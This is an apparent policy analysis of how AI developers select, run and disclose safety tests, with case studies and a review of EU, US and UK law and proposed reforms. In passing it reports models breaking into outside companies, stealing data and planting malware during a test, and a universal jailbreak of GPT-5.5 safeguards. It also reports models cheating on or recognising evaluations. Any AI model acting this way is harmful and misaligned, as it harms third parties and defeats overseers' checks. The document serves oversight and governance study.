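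Developers can also hide bad results because some tests are inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test occasionally gives no clear answer. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality. Buyers can't tell this silence from an inconclusive test, so they rate a bad product somewhat higher than they should. AI tests are inconclusive fairly often. METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Both publicly explained why. If a developer left such a test out of a system card, readers couldn't tell whether the test was inconclusive or the model had clearly failed it.

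### The incentive not to test

Requiring developers to publish every result could discourage them from testing. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), sellers test their products and disclose what they learn when disclosure is voluntary, but may decline to test when disclosure is compulsory.

If disclosure is voluntary and testing is easy, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller has to test and publish to dispel the suspicion. If disclosure is compulsory and everyone obeys the rule, a silent seller can't be hiding a bad result. Buyers then conclude that the seller has no test results and treat the product as average, so a seller can skip testing without raising suspicion.

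In the previous example, an untested model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and an overseer who accepts a risk of up to 50% would allow its release. If the developer has to publish any result it gets, testing gives it a 30% chance of losing the release and nothing in return, so it is better off not testing. An overseer with a limit of 20% would block the untested model, so the developer would have to test it to have any chance of a release. A duty to disclose therefore discourages testing only if overseers would allow untested models to be released. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a similar point about persuasion in general, that a party that gets what it wants by default has nothing to gain from producing more evidence.

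Fines for concealment can have a weaker form of the same effect. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) consider a company that chooses how much to invest in information about its product and may conceal what it finds, but risks being caught and fined. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the company look for less information, so the best level of enforcement has to balance the two effects.

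For AI, the effect would probably be a lack of effort more often than a refusal to test. A developer could run every test on its list but put little effort into elicitation, or delay following up on a worrying score. For instance, Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model starts only when the company recognises the risk. The rule therefore gives it no incentive to recognise the risk quickly, though nothing suggests that it delays on purpose.

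Outside evaluators face a similar trade-off when they set terms for the companies they evaluate. If METR had promised to name any company that dropped out, overseers would have learned more, but a company worried about being named might have refused to take part, and METR would then have seen none of its internal evidence.

These models leave out some of the reasons developers have to test. A bad result can help a company fix an AI model before release or avoid an expensive accident, even if the company never publishes it. An overseer may therefore do better with a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes selectively than with one that publishes everything but tests little. But the overseer would need a way to tell which kind of developer it was dealing with.

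### Where the models fit developers badly

Grossman assumed that the seller has no long-term relationship with any buyer, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide something. A frontier developer, however, releases several models a year and deals with largely the same governments, customers and evaluators each time. If it conceals a dangerous result that later comes out through an accident or a former employee, people will trust its next system card less. This risk deters concealment less when discovery is unlikely, as it may be for an abandoned internal test.

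Repeated dealings can also make it easier for a company to stay silent. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) shows that a company may withhold some of its good news so that people get used to its silence and infer less from it. For example, a developer that never comments on unreleased models reveals nothing when it declines to comment on an alarming one. The policy may have a good security reason, and METR asks the same of its own staff, but it weakens the inference that Grossman's buyer would draw from silence.

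Developers differ from the prosecutor in the first model, who gains as much from convicting an innocent person as from convicting a guilty one. Developers would suffer if a dangerous model caused a disaster, and many of their employees took the job because they worry about such disasters. OpenAI promptly warned about Astra's cyber abilities, which is consistent with these motives. The Anthropic employees who receive the full text of each risk report could also object if it misrepresented the evidence.

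Conscientious staff will resist an obviously rigged test more readily than one that all their colleagues consider reasonable. Because they share managers, deadlines and assumptions, they may all overlook the same weakness. A better-intentioned developer also does not always provide more information. Kamenica and Gentzkow found, in contrast to earlier work on strategic communication, that aligning two sides' interests more closely can reduce how much they communicate.

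The theoretical models also rest on the assumption that everyone knows what a test result means. In practice, no developer could design a test that passes exactly two thirds of dangerous AI models, because no developer knows which models are dangerous or how often its tests miss them. A developer therefore can't tune a test to persuade the overseer as precisely as in the first example. The overseer doesn't know these things either, so it can't do the calculation that would reveal a lax test, and experts may draw different conclusions from the same score. The numbers in these examples therefore indicate the direction of the error but not its size.

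Some unpublished bad results come from checkpoints that the developer later repaired or never released. An overseer who counted each of these results as a concealed danger would overestimate the risk, although records of the failures would still help show how well the repairs worked.

### What happened with antidepressants

Direct evidence on how much AI developers leave out is scarce, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of their tests. Medicine has better evidence because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such a list for drug trials. Companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and must fix the methods in advance. They later report the results using those methods and give the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians do their own analysis.

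Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with what medical journals had published. The 74 trials involved 12,564 patients. When the researchers could not find a publication for a trial, they asked the company in writing.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
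|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 positive ones (94%), but the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The published results also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit over a placebo by about a third, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

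Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had not been positive, so anyone who knew of a trial but could not find it in a journal should have assumed the worst, much as Grossman and Milgrom recommend. But doctors generally did not know that these trials existed.

Eleven trials were published in journals with a favourable result that was not the planned main one, so being suspicious of unpublished trials would not have caught them. Nine of these papers left out the planned result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more positive one. These trials made up almost a quarter of the 48 that looked positive. Turner and colleagues could identify them only because the FDA had the original plans.

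Turner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies and researchers did not submit the bad results or journals turned them down. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal decides which results appear in them.

An AI overseer is usually in the position of the doctors, although registering AI tests could give it a list like the FDA's. The incentives differ, however, because a negative drug trial is bad for business, whereas a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may impress customers and investors. Selective publication seems more likely for tests of safeguards or of a model's inclination to misbehave, where a bad result has no such advantage. AI developers can also accumulate more results to choose from, because they can rerun a test in a day, while a drug trial takes months and needs many patients.

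### A staff survey at Anthropic

A developer's argument can also fall short when the developer publishes its conclusion and describes its evidence openly. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. The shortcomings METR described closely resemble the problems in the models.

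Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to rule out greater ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

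That answer covers any probability from zero to almost 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they could all have given that answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Yet a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. Like a lax test, the survey put very different situations into one reassuring category, so an overseer could not use the answers to distinguish them.

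Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the other 11, who had given the reassuring answer. Some of them might also have misread the question, so checking only the five could only make the overall result more reassuring. METR considered this a minor problem because it saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

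One of the five never directly gave the lower estimate, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and wrote a second version of its review to reflect the correction.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described employees' replies as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, partly because of its own earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

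METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the danger to rule out, but progress could still speed up enormously if people only chose the direction and AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted to see an argument for it.

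Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which made METR more confident, but not enough to reach that conclusion. METR also relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the lack of any credible account, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

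Much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. An overseer who had to decide in February would not have had months of public use to examine, and would have depended far more on the survey. A model that stays inside the company never has any public use to examine. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review under the terms of the pilot, but it did not, and it removed nothing.

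METR's suggested fixes to the survey were easy to make. It asked for more participants, a description of how much each had used the model, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also recommended that Anthropic track measures that depend less on opinion, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on different research inputs.

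## What the law obliges developers to test and disclose

An overseer can't judge tests that a developer never ran or never disclosed, but a legislature can require both testing and disclosure. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government relies on a formally voluntary arrangement, and Britain relies on agreements with developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that regulation should make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a rule holds a developer to a framework it wrote itself. How much control the developer keeps depends on who chooses the tests and the tester, who sees the results, and what happens if the developer refuses.

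### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach this level. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. In addition, it must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

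The Act requires standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not name any particular test. A Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared.

Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation from its assessments, the way OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Under the code, signatories are also expected to elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could. Within these limits, the developer picks the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission could object to a weak test,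 but only if it discovered the weakness.

The code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions. A developer may go without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It may also go without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

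The first exception probably matters more in practice, because developers release many models that differ only modestly from earlier ones. A developer can use it if the new model scores no more than negligibly higher than the older one on quick, up-to-date tests, and the developer knows of no change that would raise the risk. This spares evaluators repeated work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, and a test that is too easy can hide a real difference, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

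When the rule does apply, the developer appoints the evaluators. They need expertise in the subject and adequate information security, and the developer must give them enough access, information and time. The code also asks developers to give some outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with the fewest mitigations. Developers may not retaliate against these researchers for testing or publishing, provided the researchers follow rules on matters such as handling user data and disclosing flaws. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the developer still sets the criteria for access.

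The Commission's AI Office receives much more than the public does. A signatory must send the office a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. If no outside evaluator took part, the report must explain why an exception applied. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

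Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to judge compliance when the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

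A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Even a rich developer would have reason to cooperate, but the Commission will usually start examining a model only after release, since that is when it receives the report.

The Act is harder to apply to models that never reach the market, because it exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Yet it also requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from development, and the code calls for assessment throughout a model's life. A developer could argue that a model used only by its own staff falls outside the Act until release. The Commission could reply that a released model's risks include problems that arose during its development,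 but that argument would be weak for a model that is never released.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds, test for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and manage the risks of models in internal use.

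The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers choose which tests to run for these risks. The law requires them only to describe how they use outside testers, so they can choose which ones to use or use none.

A developer that breaks a promise in its framework breaks the law, so outsiders have a reason to read the details. The developer's lawyers also have a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to devote 1% of computing power to elicitation is easier to break than a promise to make a reasonable effort. The developer may change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. It can therefore still weaken its promises, though it would be difficult to do so quietly.

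A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or at release, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. METR had to negotiate for a similar right to tell readers what was missing.

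California also requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A state official could therefore learn about a risk from an unreleased model well before the public does, but would be relying on the developer's summary of its own assessment.

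A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement or ignores its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't let the state test a model or stop a release, and a developer can turn away an outside evaluator without penalty unless its framework promised access.

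The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be the more useful part for an overseer. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. For example, Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would probably be hard to challenge, because it matched the company's best estimate. Other details depend on how officials apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

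### New York

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that most of the text be replaced with rules modelled on SB 53. The amended law still lets developers choose the tests and the testers.

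New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third law, which also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

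### Which failures developers must report

A duty to report incidents could reveal problems that no test was designed to find. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because the developers disclosed them. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody had noticed at the time.

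California's law might not have required a report on any of these break-ins. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that steals data from a stranger while trying to complete an exercise doesn't clearly fit.

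The EU's code is broader here. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model, though the exemption for testing before release could still cause disputes. Congress has considered another definition in a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft did not require actual harm but left out deception by the model. None of these rules would have produced a prompt report from Anthropic, because developers can only report what they detect and Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins.

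### Protection for staff who report risks

Employees may know about an abandoned test or an unmonitored training run that appears in no published document. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Contracts and company policies can't override this protection. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

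If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. This demanding standard helps employees who cannot see their managers' private messages.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed a hidden failure would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but is less useful when the conduct is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also limits who may receive the report: the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not mention private evaluators, so an employee who told only METR about a danger could not rely on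 this part of the law. This matters because OpenAI and Tomek Korbak disagree about whether his communications with METR were legitimate.

New York's general whistleblower law covers more people. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a legal violation or a substantial danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors' staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. But much of the work on frontier models happens in the United States, where an employee may not be able to use the directive.

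### The federal arrangement in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticizes CAISI for concentrating on national security and for describing itself as the industry's main contact in government, not as an independent evaluator.

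In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no existing statute and Congress had not passed a new law. On this reading, a developer could refuse the examination and still release its model.

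On June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models by using export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from other countries. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A company that sells to the general public can hardly check every customer's nationality at short notice, so a ban on foreign users can force it to withdraw the product for everyone. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

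On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company opposed making the vetting permanent but considered it the best way to reach a wider release.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded that Anthropic had not been a special case. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar view in October, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. These conclusions are compatible with Just Security's legal argument. A developer might well win in court against a formal licence, but it would lose weeks of sales while it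 waited and would still need the government's goodwill for its next model. Two cases in one month are strong evidence that the government can delay a release, but they don't show what test results it requires or whether it would treat every developer alike.

Outsiders can't consult the White House framework for testing AI models because the government has kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

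The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement that month about further documents, but the White House's cyber office then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, reports that the office withheld all 30 records, with national security among its reasons.

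The government has some reason to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed test of hacking or weapons knowledge might help an attacker. Neither is a reason to withhold which models the framework covers, which agency decides, and how a developer can appeal.

The results have become less visible too. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration told its testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If so, Congress, the states and the public may now learn less about these models than they did a year ago, even as the administration learns more.

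On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate accord that deals with outside auditors, and in early December they agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

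The accord has each company hire its own auditor and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". After June, though, companies may doubt that they can safely ignore the White House.

### Britain and the dispute over GPT-5.5

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power over developers. It can design its own tests, but it needs a developer's agreement to run them on an unreleased model, and that agreement also affects which results the public sees. A developer can submit a model late, in an unfinished version or not at all. Refusing has no legal consequence, and a developer that takes part has no duty to act on the institute's findings.

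When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI planned to offer the general public a version with safeguards against misuse. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests, in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak, but the institute could not verify the final version itself.

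Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might work, and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. The outside testers provide some further support for OpenAI's claim, but OpenAI organised their work and reported the result. The institute had already broken the earlier safeguards, so if the same people had tried again and failed, that would have been much stronger evidence that the repair worked.

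No law required that second attempt. The EU's code tells developers to test how well their safeguards work, but it doesn't give a government institute outside the EU the right to retest them. The Commission also did not yet have its own enforcement powers. California required OpenAI to describe how far outsiders had been involved, but would have allowed it to release the model even if those outsiders had reported a flaw that remained unfixed.

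### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess developers under a government licence. Its supporters hope this would build expertise outside the developers. A developer that can choose among several verifiers may prefer a lenient one. The Great American AI Act would have left this choice to the developer, requiring it to retain at least one CAISI-licensed verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte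 AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July, when Trahan worked on it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who is listed as sponsor in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*. The July version barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. It also allowed emergency orders against a model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order. These orders would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have given Anthropic a clearer route of appeal than it had in June. The revised bill drops the override of stronger state laws and sets no binding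 federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that refused a test could not release its model, and the government could block the release without proving that the model was dangerous. The drawback is that a slow or overcautious regulator could hold back a safe model.

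The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would take the most decisions away from developers. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The government would also set safety standards that models must meet. The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers, and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Apart from the power to halt a model in an emergency, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

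| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | New regulator sets up the system, without binding safety standards | New regulator sets up the system | Government, which also sets standards for models |
| Who does the testing? | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who sees the results? | Verifiers, and the regulator when it considers blocking a model | Verifiers, and the regulator that approves releases | Government evaluators at first hand |
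| What follows a refusal? | The government can block a dangerous model | No approval, so no release | Civil penalties; the government can block the model |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would have involved a government tester before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because that model was still in development. It would also require the government to find many skilled evaluators quickly. OpenAI doubts that the government has the expertise, and the bill's 18-month delay suggests that its sponsors expect the preparations to take time.

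### What the rules in force leave to developers

The next table leaves out the bills and includes New York, whose law applies from January 2027.

| | Who chooses the tests? | Who chooses the tester? | Who sees the results? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer, within the code's four risks; the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; possible withdrawal of the model |
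| California | Developer | Developer, which may choose nobody | Public summaries; state officials also see summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation of the law or the developer's own framework |
| New York | Developer | Developer | Public summaries; state officials receive incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal | Unpublished framework | Government for early access; developer for the auditor | Government | Nothing on paper; export controls in practice |
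| Britain | Institute, for models it receives | Developer decides whether to admit the institute | Institute, and the public as far as the agreement allows | Nothing |

The Commission's power to run its own evaluation is the clearest legal limit on developers' control, but it applies mostly after release. Before then, all the published rules let developers decide which checkpoint their own teams test, how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities and how they score the runs. Developers are expected to follow good practice on these points under the EU's code, and to describe their approach under California's rules. Under either set of rules, two careful developers could still test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

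Developers also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. The code requires them to define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, and the state laws require them to publish how they do it. One developer can therefore accept a result that would make another delay a release, unless the secret federal framework contains a common standard.

Developers also keep most of the control over outsiders' access. Before a model is released, an evaluator can't use any of these laws to demand internal transcripts or a version of the model without refusal training. The EU's requirement of adequate access comes closest, but it helps only evaluators the developer has already appointed.

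Developers decide which studies to begin and which to abandon. EU developers must document their evaluation results, and California developers must summarise the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. None of the published rules clearly requires developers to list every test they started.

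## Ways to take the choice of tests and testers away from the developer

Governments could give some of these decisions to someone other than the developer. The proposals differ mainly in which decision they would move: who tests the models, who pays, what the testers see, which tests count, or who reads the results. The best evidence is on the choice of tester and comes from factories in western India.

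### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules include strong safeguards. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certificates for false reports.

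In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new auditing system and left the other 240 in the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy,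 so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

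Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts support each other. Re-checks do little if auditors can still win business with a reputation for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. A government that copied only one part could therefore get much less than an 80% improvement.

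### What carries over to AI

In an AI version, a public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to models by lot or in rotation, so a developer could no longer look for a lenient evaluator or drop a harsh one. This would also address the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access, which ordinary conflict-of-interest rules leave in place. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published such rules as a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. Gujarat's safeguards were also rules about auditors' conduct, and they failed while the plants hired the auditors.

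The re-checks would be much harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same outlet with the same method should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit in the same units. AI evaluators have no agreed measure. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. If an assigned evaluator had reported the lowest figure and a re-checker the highest, nobody could have said which was accurate. A bonus for matching the re-check might even do harm, because evaluators could earn it most safely by using a standard set-up and never trying anything unusual.

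A second team could still check simpler things, such as whether the evaluator tested the right checkpoint and reported every run. If an evaluator had falsified five results and the second team repeated a random 20% of all results, the chance of repeating at least one false result would be about 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten false results, it would be 89%. Re-checks are therefore a decent defence against fraud, which was the problem in Gujarat. But AI evaluators have more often lacked time or access, and re-checks wouldn't help with that.

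Surprise checks are also less useful for AI models than for Gujarat's plants, because a model may recognise a test even if nobody at the company knows about it. The plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their pollution controls on the day, so unannounced re-checks were valuable.

Assigning evaluators to developers would take up developers' time, because they would have to brief and clear people they had not chosen. Developers could still influence the result by choosing which checkpoint, records and staff to make available. They could also offer the evaluator a job, though a waiting period between assessing a company and working for it would make the offer less tempting.

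### Who pays

A central fund could get its money from taxes or from a levy on developers. For example, a levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million a year. The developer would owe this money regardless of what the evaluators found.

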